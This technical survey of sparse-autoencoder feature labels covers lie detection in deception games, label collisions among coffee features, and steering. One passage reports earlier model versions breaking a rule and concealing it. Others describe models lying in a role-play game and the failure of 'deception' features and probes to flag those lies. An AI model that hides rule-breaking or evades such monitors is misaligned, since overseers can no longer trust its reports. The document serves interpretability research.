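Misses do the most harm when someone treats an inactive feature as evidence that a behavior is absent, for example by watching a "deception" feature to check that a model is being honest. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined such features while models were lying.

They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players hide their side. Each model received a written history of five rounds and had to give a speech in the sixth. The prompt made it the Fascist Leader, who wins if elected president, and told it to play ruthlessly to win. Two other players demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them, and the new president could pardon offenders. Lying therefore gave the model a better chance of winning than admitting its role.

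All 38 models lied at least once, but not every model lied every time. Grok 3, for instance, lied in 2 of 10 trials. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, in most cases too few for a reliable rate.

For Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the Gemma Scope labels for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty" and checked whether the features fired:

| Feature | Label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
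| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly silent |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly silent |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly silent |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly silent |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Fired reliably |

They then tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The dashboard lets a user set a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (as strong as possible). The players were now snails and slugs, to avoid politics. The team tried more than 100 hand-picked features. Many had labels about deception, lying or scheming, and others were about identity or reporting.

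Turning down a deception feature never made the model tell the truth. When playing the leader of the slugs, the model still claimed to be a snail with the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either extreme. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it also made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. One feature, "People falling for deception or trickery", could make the model lie when turned up to its maximum, on prompts where it had otherwise been honest, so deception features did have some effect.

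The experiment is best read as a pilot, because the researchers had no computing budget and call their findings preliminary. The dashboard's fixed range also limits what a failure can prove, since the setting may have been too weak to change the model's choice or so strong that it broke the model's output.

### A feature about deception need not track deceiving

The lying model wrote "I am a Snail," which an honest model with that role would also write. Nothing in the sentence is about deception, and it is a lie only because the prompt assigned the model a different role much earlier.

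The labels came from ordinary text, in which deception is mostly something that people describe, such as a betrayal in a novel or a politician's broken promise. A feature can fire on all such descriptions, and be correctly labeled "deception", without having any connection to whether the model is telling the truth. We therefore can't infer from the label that the feature will fire when the model deceives.

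On this reading, the feature should also give false alarms when used as a lie detector, because it would fire when a model honestly summarizes the life of a con man. The reading also explains the banana result, because suppressing a topic removes mentions of it, and a lie about being a snail doesn't mention deception, so there is nothing to remove.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also found that the average activations of many unlabelled features could separate responses in which a Llama model carried out an insider trade from responses in which it refused. Features that track conduct could explain this, but features for topics and formats would be enough, because a response that places a trade contains an order and a refusal doesn't. In the labelled version, the features that differed most included ones for securities regulation, financial transactions, trade-execution code and quantity fields.

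The topic reading fits less well with the prompt of the original game, which explicitly mentions deception in its opening description and again in its rule about speeches. A feature for the topic should have fired on those words, whatever the model went on to write. The conclusion therefore depends on which tokens someone examines. The topic reading predicts that the features won't fire during the speech, but if they don't fire on the prompt either, that would suggest the labels are wrong or much too broad. The secrecy feature is ambiguous for the same reason, because the game is about hidden roles.

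### Other explanations for the silence

The labels may be wrong, as automatic labels often are. "Deception and betrayal" might be a poor description of a feature that fires on, say, adultery in film plots. This is the easiest explanation to test, by writing 50 varied passages about deception and checking whether the feature fires on them.

It is also possible that no single feature represents lying. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes to detect several kinds of lie. On Gemma 2 27B, probes on autoencoder features did about as well as probes on the model's raw activity, so the autoencoder had not isolated a cleaner signal. (Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that their detectors based on autoencoders were generally worse than those on raw activity.)

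The probes also transferred badly between kinds of lie. On another model, Mistral Small 3.1, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.84 for lies about matters such as whether the model is human, but only 0.13 for false denials of hazardous knowledge. Chance is 0.5, so the probe usually ranked those denials as more honest than truthful answers. Probes trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on reached 1.00 and 0.95, though they examined the model's activity at a follow-up question rather than at the lie itself. If one feature fired on every lie, a probe trained on one kind should have worked better on another. This is evidence for several mechanisms, but a failed probe can't rule out a common one.

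Finally, the game may not involve deception in the relevant sense. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. An actor who plays a liar isn't trying to fool the audience, and a model prompted to play the Fascist Leader may be in the same position. Bluffing is a normal move in the game, and the other players don't exist. If the model treats the whole thing as fiction, a feature for real deception should not fire, and DeLeeuw and colleagues would have observed it working correctly. They concede part of this, noting that they can't claim the lying was spontaneous because the model was instructed to play ruthlessly.

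This seems to be the most serious objection to using the study as evidence about deception detectors. It is a weaker defense of the labels, because "Deception and manipulation" doesn't exclude games, and a user who relied on that label would not expect games to be an exception.

### Cases where the features did respond

Two other studies found features that seem to track what a model does. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Suppressing ten features for secrecy and concealment made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it before. Amplifying those features made the model withhold the word in 21%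 of the cases where it had revealed it before.

These effects are much stronger than anything in the game, but the design doesn't separate the topic of secrecy from the act of keeping a secret. Lim and colleagues found their features by starting from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt and tracing what those words influenced, and they kept only features that had already changed an answer when steered. Suppressing such a feature may only weaken the instruction to keep the secret. If the instruction no longer affects the model, it will give the word when asked without being any more honest. Amplification also backfired, making the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been withholding it.

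The other case comes from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests. In rare sessions, earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then hid what they had done. Features related to strategic manipulation and concealment fired during the cover-ups. In one session, the model accidentally found a forbidden answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, but several became active once the answer appeared.

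A feature for conduct should behave this way, and nobody had told the model to play a liar. But the evidence is only two transcripts, and in one of them the model was also reasoning in words about how to avoid looking suspicious, which could activate a topic feature. The firings on lines of code are harder to explain as a response to the topic.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

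The test has to vary topic and conduct independently. The snail game allows this with little extra work, because the prompt can make the model either a snail or a slug. When both versions produce "I am a Snail", the words are identical and only one is a lie. A third text, in which the model gives an honest account of a fraud, supplies the topic without the conduct. The readings then predict different results, counting only activations on the model's own words:

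| Reading | Honest account of a fraud | True "I am a Snail" | False "I am a Snail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature follows the topic | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| The feature follows the model's conduct | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| The label is wrong | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Lying involves many features | Fires or silent | Silent | Silent, but a probe on many features can tell it from the true version |
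| The game isn't real deception | Silent | Silent | Silent here, but fires on lies outside any assigned role |

For the last row, the tester needs a different kind of lie. Cundy and Gleave's DolusChat dataset is a useful start, with about 65,000 prompts that each have one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one, a company's finance chief asks an app's assistant about rumours of a problem, and the assistant either admits that the app recommended unsuitable content to children or denies that anything happened. But other language models wrote these answers, and a model that only reads a denial isn't lying. The tester should therefore have the model under test write its own answers, then sort them into truthful and deceptive ones.

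Smith and colleagues recommend testing whether a lie is strategic by changing the situation slightly and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In the snail game, another player could say they have already seen the model's role card. A model that is trying to create a false belief would then have little reason to keep claiming to be a snail, while one that is following a script may continue anyway. Another test is to tell the model to stop role-playing and ask it to describe itself. When Smith and colleagues did this after prompts from a popular honesty benchmark, Gemini nearly always dropped its character. It had already rated many of those prompts as implausible.

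The number of lies tested also matters, because a feature that is silent on 100 independent lies could still fire on up to about 3% of similar lies. Someone who screens 100 features for a difference between true and false statements should expect about five to pass a 5% significance test by luck, so any promising feature needs a second test on new prompts.

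## Comparing a feature with others on the same theme

A label can pass the tests for false alarms and misses and still fit a dozen other features equally well. Someone who searches for "coffee" to find a feature for steering a model gets a list of features with similar labels. To choose well, they need to compare the features directly and see how each differs from the others.

### Five coffee features in one layer

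In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, five features have labels that mention coffee. For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that ought to activate that feature strongly:

| Feature | Label | Some of its ten terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7546 | References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Merlot, Espresso, Latte, Rosé |
| 9463 | Mentions of coffee and related terms | Coffee, Caffeine, Beans, Grinder |
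| 15276 | References to coffee and coffee-related experiences | First sip, Steaming mug, Bitter comfort |
| 17350 | References to cafés and coffee culture | Barista, Latte art, Corner café |
| 28590 | References to coffee and its cultural significance | Espresso diplomacy, Coffee as ritual, Global bean trade |

They recorded how strongly every feature fired on every term. To put features with different ranges on one scale, they divided each feature's activations by its maximum. They then rescaled the values within each list and added them up over the ten terms. Each row below is a feature, each column is a list of terms, and the bold values are for a feature's own list:

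| Feature | Terms for 7546 | Terms for 9463 | Terms for 15276 | Terms for 17350 | Terms for 28590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7546 (drinks) | **0.48** | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 9463 (coffee) | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| 15276 (experiences) | 3.38 | 1.81 | **0.86** | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| 17350 (cafés) | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | **4.18** | 3.35 |
| 28590 (culture) | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | **1.09** |

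If the labels described what distinguishes these features, the bold value would be the highest in its column. Ronge and colleagues did not find this pattern and concluded that the labels are unsuitable for telling the five features apart.

Two of the five columns, those for plain coffee terms and cafés, peak on the diagonal. This is weak evidence for the labels, because if each column peaked in a random row, at least two would peak on the diagonal about 26% of the time. Comparing values within a column also ignores that some features fire more than others on everything. A fairer method is to compare each value with an expected value, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the table total (42.4). On its own terms, the café feature has an expected value of 3.15 and an actual value of 4.18, while the experiences feature has an expected value of 1.47 and an actual value of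 only 0.86. The other three features are within 20% of their expected values. So the café label gets some support, and the experiences label looks wrong or at least unhelpful.

The choice of terms explains part of the failure. Half of the drinks list is coffee drinks, which fit "mentions of coffee and related terms" just as well. A feature that matches that general label should fire on every list, and feature 9463 does. Its highest value, 4.16, is for the culture list, where phrases such as "Coffee as community" contain the word "coffee". The diagonal test counts this as an error, although this behavior matches the feature's label. In the experiences list, however, only "Coffee break" contains the word, and "Bitter comfort" may have nothing to do with coffee.

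Isolated terms are also a poor test of any feature that depends on context. The drinks feature fires on what follows "cup of" or "drank" but not on "coffee" alone, so its low values were predictable. Putting each term into a sentence, such as "She drank a glass of Merlot", would have been a fairer test. The sums also don't show how strong each response was, since a value of 2 could come from a few strong responses or many weak ones.

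The table shows that the five features differ a good deal, but their labels don't describe the differences. For example, on the drinks list, which includes "Espresso" and "Latte", the culture feature has a value of 0 and the experiences feature has a value of 3.38.

### Coffee features across the layers

Ronge and colleagues found over 150 features with "coffee" in the label among the roughly one million features in the 32 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. At least eleven of these labels also mention cancer, usually in connection with studies of coffee drinkers. Perhaps the same few articles on that subject appeared repeatedly among the examples, in which case the labels partly reflect the text collection.

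Three features, at layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same label, "references to coffee". On a paragraph about a barista, the layer 6 and layer 19 features fire on and around the coffee terms. The layer 29 feature doesn't, because it responds to the letters "coff". The features also have different steering effects. With the prompt "My favorite drink is" and a coefficient of 5, the layer 6 feature makes the model repeat the word "coffee" until the text becomes incoherent. The layer 19 feature produces a fluent paragraph about drinking coffee, and with the layer 29 feature the model still names a margarita as its favorite. Some of this difference probably comes from the layers, since steering tends to be chaotic in early layers and weak in late ones.

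Ronge and colleagues discuss only these three, but their full list contains more repeated labels. The well-behaved coffee feature at layer 18 is labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", as are features at layers 7 and 23. Four features share the label "references to coffee and coffee-related establishments". Any claim about "the coffee feature" therefore needs to specify the feature's layer and number.

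Two features at layer 27 differ in a way that their labels don't show. Feature 4442 has a label about coffee experiences and related cultural practices, and feature 11953 has one about coffee and its cultural significance. Both fire to a similar degree on "arabica", "robusta" and "roastery", but only feature 4442 fires on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino". Feature 11953 probably responds to coffee as a bean or a product, not as a drink. The culture feature at layer 18 has the same label as feature 11953 and also doesn't fire on coffee drinks.

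(Anyone who repeats such tests should check every token of a term. On "cappuccino", the coffee features that fire at all do so only on the middle token, "app", so a tester who looks only at the last token would record a miss.)

### How much a label narrows the search

McCann uses the term "descriptive collision" for many features having the same label, and measured it on labels that people wrote for the research project Sparse Feature Circuits. The 722 features, from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, have only 235 distinct labels. About 82% share their label with at least one other feature, and 101 are labeled "plural nouns".

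A label covers an average of 3.07 features, but a feature that a user picks at random shares its label with at least 20 others on average, based on the group sizes in the paper. The second figure is higher because large groups contain more features, so a randomly chosen feature is likely to come from one.

McCann also measures how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking one feature out of N takes log₂ N bits. If n features share a label, someone who has read it still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. Averaging these leftover bits over all features and subtracting them from the total gives the label resolution:

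resolution = log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

The sum runs over the distinct labels. Take eight features with four labels:

| Label | Features with it | Share of the eight | Bits still needed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Tea | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Wine | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Cocoa | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

Identifying one of eight features takes 3 bits of information. After reading the label, a reader still needs 1.25 bits, so the labels provide 1.75. That amount could range from 0 bits, if all eight features shared a label, to 3 bits, if each had a different one.

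Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits, or 70%, which leaves 2.85. A reader who knows the label is still about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely features.

### Why a detection score can't see the problem

A detection score depends on a feature's label and on where that feature fires. Other features affect the score only by chance, when text they fire on is included among the passages where the first one doesn't fire.

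Suppose two features are both labelled "references to coffee", but one fires on coffee as a drink and the other on coffee as a crop. For each, a judge accepts 90 of 100 passages on which the feature fires and rejects 98 of 100 random passages on which it doesn't, so both labels score 0.94. Yet a judge given one passage about drinking coffee and one about growing it could only guess which activates the first feature. McCann proves an exact version of this, in which two features with the same label and the same firings on the test texts must get the same score. The proof is trivial, as McCann largely acknowledges, but it matters in practice because optimizing an explainer for high detection scores does not push it to mention what distinguishes a feature from its neighbours.

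Detection is most misleading for themes that are rare in ordinary text, like coffee. "Plural nouns" is a weaker example because it fits nearly any passage, which would lower its detection score. The same is true of the label about verbs that did well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

### How far to trust the counts

The figures overstate the problem in some respects. The corpus covers two models and many layers, and a model may well represent plural nouns in every layer. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 sites, or fewer than six per site on average. A site is one component, such as the attention output, at one layer, and nobody would expect a label to show which layer a feature comes from. Still, ten features labeled "she" all come from a single site, so features within one autoencoder can also share a label.

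The features aren't a random sample. They come from work on a few tasks, mostly grammatical ones, and the most common labels are about singular and plural nouns, verbs and subjects. Many features collected because they help a model make verbs agree with nouns will be about nouns. The annotators also sometimes recorded differences in separate notes, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages" for features labelled "plural nouns". McCann counts only the labels, which leaves out some of the information the annotators recorded.

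The feature counts also don't add up. The paper lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia and removes one duplicate, which leaves 746, not 722. The discrepancy hardly affects the main result. If all 24 missing features had unique labels, the proportion of features that share a label would fall from 82% to 79%.

In other respects, the figures understate how often features share a label. McCann matches labels letter by letter, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different. More importantly, shared labels become more common as features are added. The 235 labels can supply at most 7.9 bits of information, while identifying one feature out of a million takes about 20. A label that is unique among 722 features could easily apply to dozens of others in the full autoencoder.

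McCann did not measure machine-written labels, but *SAEExplainer* did, for 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. It uses a rate meant to catch features that get similar labels although their decoder directions are quite different. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.7% for labels by the paper's own explainer. These percentages aren't comparable with the 82%, because the rate compares the meanings of labels and leaves out features whose directions really are close. But they do suggest that a good part of the collision problem comes from careless labeling and that a better explainer can reduce it.

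The most basic objection is that a shared label can be true. All 101 features may fire on plural nouns, and McCann doesn't deny it. Whether sharing a label is a problem depends on how the label is used. A common label helps someone find all the coffee features so they can remove every trace of coffee from a model's output. But someone who wants to steer with one feature, or who claims that the model uses "the plural noun feature" to choose a verb, has to compare the features to say which one they mean and how it differs from the rest.

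### Finding the features to compare

An autoencoder with 16,384 features has 134 million pairs of features, so the comparison has to start from a short list. Searching the labels is a quick way to make one, but it relies on the same labels the comparison is meant to test. The main alternatives are to look for features that fire on the same texts or for features with similar decoder directions.

The usual measure of shared firing is the Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. If one feature fires on 300 tokens and another on 200, and they share 100, the overlap is 100/400, or 0.25. McCann uses this measure to choose neighbours.

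A search by overlap can't find features that cover separate parts of a theme. Kim and colleagues give an example from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Feature 13143 fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Feature 13256 fires only on "state". An expert who used their tool noticed that the "sta" feature seemed to cover every such word except "state". Each feature's label was accurate, and the expert saw the gap only by reading the two sets of examples side by side. The features never seem to fire on the same token, so their overlap would be zero, and a search by overlap would rank this pair below millions of others.

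Kim and colleagues' tool finds such pairs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, with a default threshold of 0.40. This is far above chance, since two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Kim and colleagues call a split incoherent if the boundary between the features is arbitrary. Three experts put between 18 and 57 of the 16,384 features in this category. That suggests such splits are rare, although a classifier trained on the experts' judgements made many of the decisions.

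One reason to compare decoder directions rather than the encoder's firing rules is that redundancy in decoder directions can survive training. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that two features with nearly the same firing rule would fire together, so training could merge them into one and reduce the sparsity penalty. But the standard training objective doesn't discourage two features from having similar decoder directions if they fire at different times.

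Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding and describe a case in Pythia 160M. One feature fires on "the", and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a cosine of only 0.21. On the test texts, the features fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together, an overlap of 7/366, or 0.019. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activity in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. The two directions raised the score of the word "aim" by 0.56 and 0.61, and the overall changes had a cosine of 0.94. Similar vectors often have similar effects, so this result adds little independent evidence, but it does confirm that decoder similarity can reveal a relation that firing patterns don't show.

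Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of feature pairs with closely aligned decoder directions fire mostly on different inputs. In another 15.3%, one feature fires almost only where the other does. Pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 were concentrated among the features that contribute most to the total activation, which users are most likely to come across.

Decoder similarity has a blind spot too, because it can miss a strong specific feature that has absorbed a general one. The measures therefore complement each other:

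| Relation between the features | Jaccard overlap | Decoder similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | High | High |
| One theme divided between them | Near zero | Usually high |
| A strong specific feature that has absorbed a general one | Near zero | Can be low |
| One fires only within the other's texts | Limited by the rarer feature | Varies |
| Different concepts that share a context | Can be high | Usually low |

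In the fourth case, if one feature fires 50 times, always where another feature also fires, and the other fires 1,000 times, their overlap is only 0.05. Dividing the shared firings by the rarer feature's total gives 1, which shows that the rarer feature fires only when the other does.

A practical short list would combine the ten nearest features by decoder direction, the ten with the most overlap, and any others found by searching labels. Feature pages on Neuronpedia can include a list of the most similar features by cosine similarity. To catch absorption, one can also take texts that fit the label but do not activate the feature, and check which other features fire on them.

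Grouping features into clusters takes more care, because two features in the same cluster may not be similar to each other. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) links any two features of Mistral 7B with a cosine of at least 0.5 and puts all features that are linked, directly or through other features, in one cluster. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so two features that are both linked to a third could be 120 degrees apart. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) avoids such chains by requiring every pair in a cluster to meet the threshold. It also averages its count of duplicates over thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, because the count depends heavily on the threshold.

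Even loosely linked clusters span more than one direction. In Mistral 7B clusters with more than three features, the median ratio of features to the dimensions needed to capture 80% of their variation was 1.67. At that ratio, a cluster of ten features would need about six dimensions.

### Scoring a label against its neighbours

The next step after making the short list is to collect texts on which one feature fires and the other doesn't. Random passages are unsuitable, and the top-activating examples aren't enough on their own because both features may fire on them.

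McCann's discrimination score uses these texts in pairs. One text in each pair activates the feature but not its neighbour, and the other does the reverse. A judge reads the feature's label and estimates how likely the feature is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates the feature gets the higher estimate, averaged over the neighbours. A label that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5.

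Here is an invented example for a feature that fires on coffee as a drink, with ten pairs for each of three neighbours:

| Neighbour fires on | Correct with "references to coffee" | Correct with "coffee that someone drinks or orders" |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee as a crop | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cafés | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Tea | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Discrimination score | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The old label has a respectable average only because it makes the feature easy to tell apart from the tea feature. It is useless for telling the feature apart from the crop feature, so it makes sense to report the lowest value along with the average. The new label does slightly worse on tea, perhaps because "drinks or orders" also fits tea.

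McCann suggests using eight neighbours with four pairs each. A judge that guesses will get all four pairs right for a given neighbour about 6% of the time, so this will often happen for at least one of the eight. A claim about one particular neighbour needs at least 30 pairs. Over all 32 pairs, a judge that guesses will score between about 0.33 and 0.67 in 95% of cases, so 32 pairs are enough to spot a hopeless label but not to rank decent ones.

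The formula gives no credit for a tie, but a judge will often give both texts the same estimate when the label fits both. Counting a tie as half a success keeps the chance score at 0.5. The score also can't be computed for some pairs. If an "espresso" feature fires only where a general coffee feature does, no text activates the espresso feature alone. The espresso label can still be tested by comparing texts where both features fire with texts where only the general one does. If two features always fire together, there are no texts to compare, and the features can't be told apart by where they fire.

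McCann gives pseudocode for the score but no results from running it, so nobody knows yet what a typical label would score. The paper also describes an alternative that needs less compute, which divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label. This is too crude to be much use. A true label with a score of 0.9 would drop to 0.45 if one other feature shared it, and an explainer could get back to 0.9 by adding a meaningless word to make the label unique.

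### Writing the difference into the label

The explainer can use the same texts to write a better label. It gets passages on which only the feature fires, passages on which only the neighbour fires, and an instruction to name the theme and then the difference. For the two features at layer 27, this might give "coffee, as beans or drinks" for feature 4442 and "coffee beans and roasting, but not coffee drinks" for feature 11953. These labels are guesses based on a handful of isolated words, but unlike the current ones, they lead to different predictions about when each feature fires.

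Ordinary labelling doesn't provide this contrast. Jiang and colleagues use random phrases that don't activate the feature, and these would seldom mention coffee. Ma and colleagues use close sentences, which come nearer to the contrast but needn't activate any particular neighbouring feature.

Image models provide some evidence that contrast helps. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a model wrote three labels for each of 200 neurons, and the number of distinct labels out of 600 rose from 390 with activating images alone to 529 when contrasting images were added. For one neuron, the activating images showed women in various settings and the contrasting ones showed mainly men, so the label focused on the women rather than the settings. Some of the repeats may have been among the three labels for a single neuron, so the gain in telling neurons apart could be smaller than it looks.

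Explainers can also learn to write more precise labels without seeing neighbouring features. *SAEExplainer* trains a model to write labels that another model can use to produce text that activates the feature. Two neighbouring features in Llama 3.1 8B had default labels about "phrases indicating possession" and the word "have" in various forms. The trained explainer wrote that one fires on "has" and the other mainly on "have" and "had", a difference that a reader can check quickly.

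A more distinctive label isn't necessarily more accurate. With only ten passages on each side, the explainer may base the label on a coincidence, such as all the crop passages being about Brazil, so the new label needs a discrimination test on fresh texts. It also needs to be tested again for false alarms and misses, because a label that separates a feature from its neighbours may be too narrow to cover everything the feature responds to.

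### Deciding what a pair is

The comparison should conclude how the two features are related, based on both when they fire and what they do to the model's output, since neither is enough alone. Features for the tokens "Eiffel" and "Tower" would never fire on the same token and might both make the model write about Paris, but they aren't an arbitrary split of one concept. Measuring overlap by passage as well as by token helps, because these two would often fire in the same passage.

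The hardest distinction to make is between a meaningful split and an arbitrary one. As with absorption, it helps to ask whether someone who knew only the theme could have proposed the boundary beforehand. Many people would think of dividing coffee into drinks and beans, for example. A label for words that start with "sta", except "state", might predict new firings perfectly, but hardly anyone would think of that exception.

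| Verdict | When the features fire | What they do | How to label and use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | On nearly all the same tokens, with strengths that rise and fall together | The same thing | Give both the same label and note the other's number |
| Meaningful split | On different parts of the theme, or one within the other's part, with a boundary that someone could have proposed beforehand | Share an effect on the theme but differ in detail | Name the theme and the part that each covers |
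| Arbitrary split | On different tokens, with exceptions that the theme doesn't explain | Much the same thing as far as the theme is concerned | State the exception, and use both features to cover the theme |
| Unrelated | Separately, or together only because their subjects share a context | Different things | Write labels that don't suggest a common theme |

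## Testing what the feature does to the model's output

A feature could fire on every mention of coffee but have no effect on the model's output, or only make "shop" more likely as the next word. Its firing pattern would look the same in both cases, so researchers have to change its activation and see how the output changes.

### "Dallas" and "say a capital"

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A "Dallas" feature would fire on the word "Dallas" in this or any other sentence, so its top-activating examples would make its label obvious. A "say a capital" feature would fire on "is", at the end of the sentence, and raise the scores of Austin, Paris and other capitals. Across its top-activating examples, it would fire on words such as "is", "in" and "to", so an explainer could easily label it "verbs and prepositions" and miss that the next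 word in these passages is a capital.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) credits Arad and colleagues with distinguishing input features from output features. Input features mainly capture patterns in the text, while output features have an effect on the model's output that a person can understand. Automatic labels describe the input side, so they suit input features much better.

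The two types should also react differently to the same test. Ablating the "Dallas" feature should stop the model from answering "Austin", because the model needs the city to work out the state. But adding the same feature to a prompt about breakfast might not make the model write "Dallas". Failed steering is therefore only weak evidence against a label that describes what a feature responds to.

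### Steering, ablation and two shortcuts

Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction d to the model's activity x:

x′ = x + αd

The strength α means different things in different papers. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp the activation to a fixed value, while Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, add a multiple of a scale such as the feature's maximum activation. Suppose a feature has a maximum of 10, and someone sets the strength to 2:

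| Meaning of "strength 2" | New activation where the feature was at 3 | New activation where it was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Clamp to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Add twice the current activation | 9 | 0 |
| Add twice the maximum | 23 | 20 |

Ronge and colleagues describe their coefficient in two ways, which correspond to the first and third rows. The first is more plausible for most of their examples, because multiplying the activation of a silent feature leaves it at zero. (Their coffee feature does fire on the start-of-text marker, so the third can't be ruled out entirely.)

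Ablation removes what the feature contributed at a token where its activation was f:

x′ = x − fd

A feature's effect is the difference between the model's scores for the next token with and without the feature. Both runs have to treat the reconstruction error the same way. Suppose the original model gives "coffee" a score of 12.0, the autoencoder's full reconstruction gives 11.2, and the reconstruction without the feature gives 10.9. The feature's effect is 0.3. Comparing 10.9 with the original model's 12.0 would give 1.1, but 0.8 of that comes from the reconstruction error. Hoang and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing the two reconstructions.

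Ablating thousands of features one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects by attribution. They choose an output score, such as the score for "coffee", and compute its gradient g, which gives the change in the score for a tiny change in each number in x. The estimate for every feature then follows from a single pass backwards through the model:

effect ≈ f × (g · d)

If the activation is 4 and g · d is 0.25, attribution predicts that ablation would lower the score by 1. This estimate assumes that the score changes linearly as the activation falls to zero, which may not be true when the change is large.

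Attribution can still be a very good estimate of ablation's effect. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that attribution tracked ablation much better than activation did, and Ronge and colleagues cite this as a reason not to label features by their activations. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 ablations of 57 features in Pythia-410M. The size of the attribution had a correlation of 0.987 with the size of the effect on the chosen score. Activation strength had a correlation of 0.896 with how far the whole set of next-token probabilities moved. So a feature that fires strongly probably matters to the output, but you can't tell from its strength which words it favours.

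The other shortcut needs no text at all. A language model's last step compares its final activity with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and one can compare a decoder direction with the same vectors:

token scores = W_U · norm(d)

W_U holds the token vectors, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before this step. The feature directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, these tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". The calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it tends to work better for features in late layers than for those in early ones.

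### Margaritas, tennis and pigeons

Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with features whose labels suggest an obvious result:

| Feature | Prompt | Unsteered answer | Steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee (18/9463) | My favorite drink is | A margarita | Coffee at 2 |
| Tennis (16/12285) | My favorite sport is | Baseball | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics (18/16371) | An example for a bird is | The hummingbird | The American Robin at 2, 5 and 10 |
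| Effects of coffee on health (15/4922) | My favorite drink is | A margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea at 6, tea and broken syntax at 8 |

They find the detour through soccer hard to explain, but it could come about quite easily. Suppose each unit of steering raises the score of "tennis" by 1.2 and that of "soccer" by 0.3, and leaves "baseball" alone. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampling setting in these experiments, invented starting scores of 10 for baseball, 9.8 for soccer and 8.2 for tennis would give these probabilities, ignoring all other words:

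| Strength | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| 1 | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| 2 | 15% | 34% | 51% |

The most likely sport changes from baseball to soccer to tennis, although the feature promotes "tennis" throughout. The generated text shows only which word was chosen. Recording the score of "tennis" directly would show it rising at every step, and would take only one run per prompt, with no sampling.

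The tea result may have an equally simple cause. At strength 5 the model wrote "a simple cup of coffee", and at strength 6 it wrote "a simple cup of hot tea". "Tea" is a very natural word after "hot", so the feature may only have led the model to write "hot". Ronge and colleagues see the switch to tea as a first sign of the model breaking, which is also possible.

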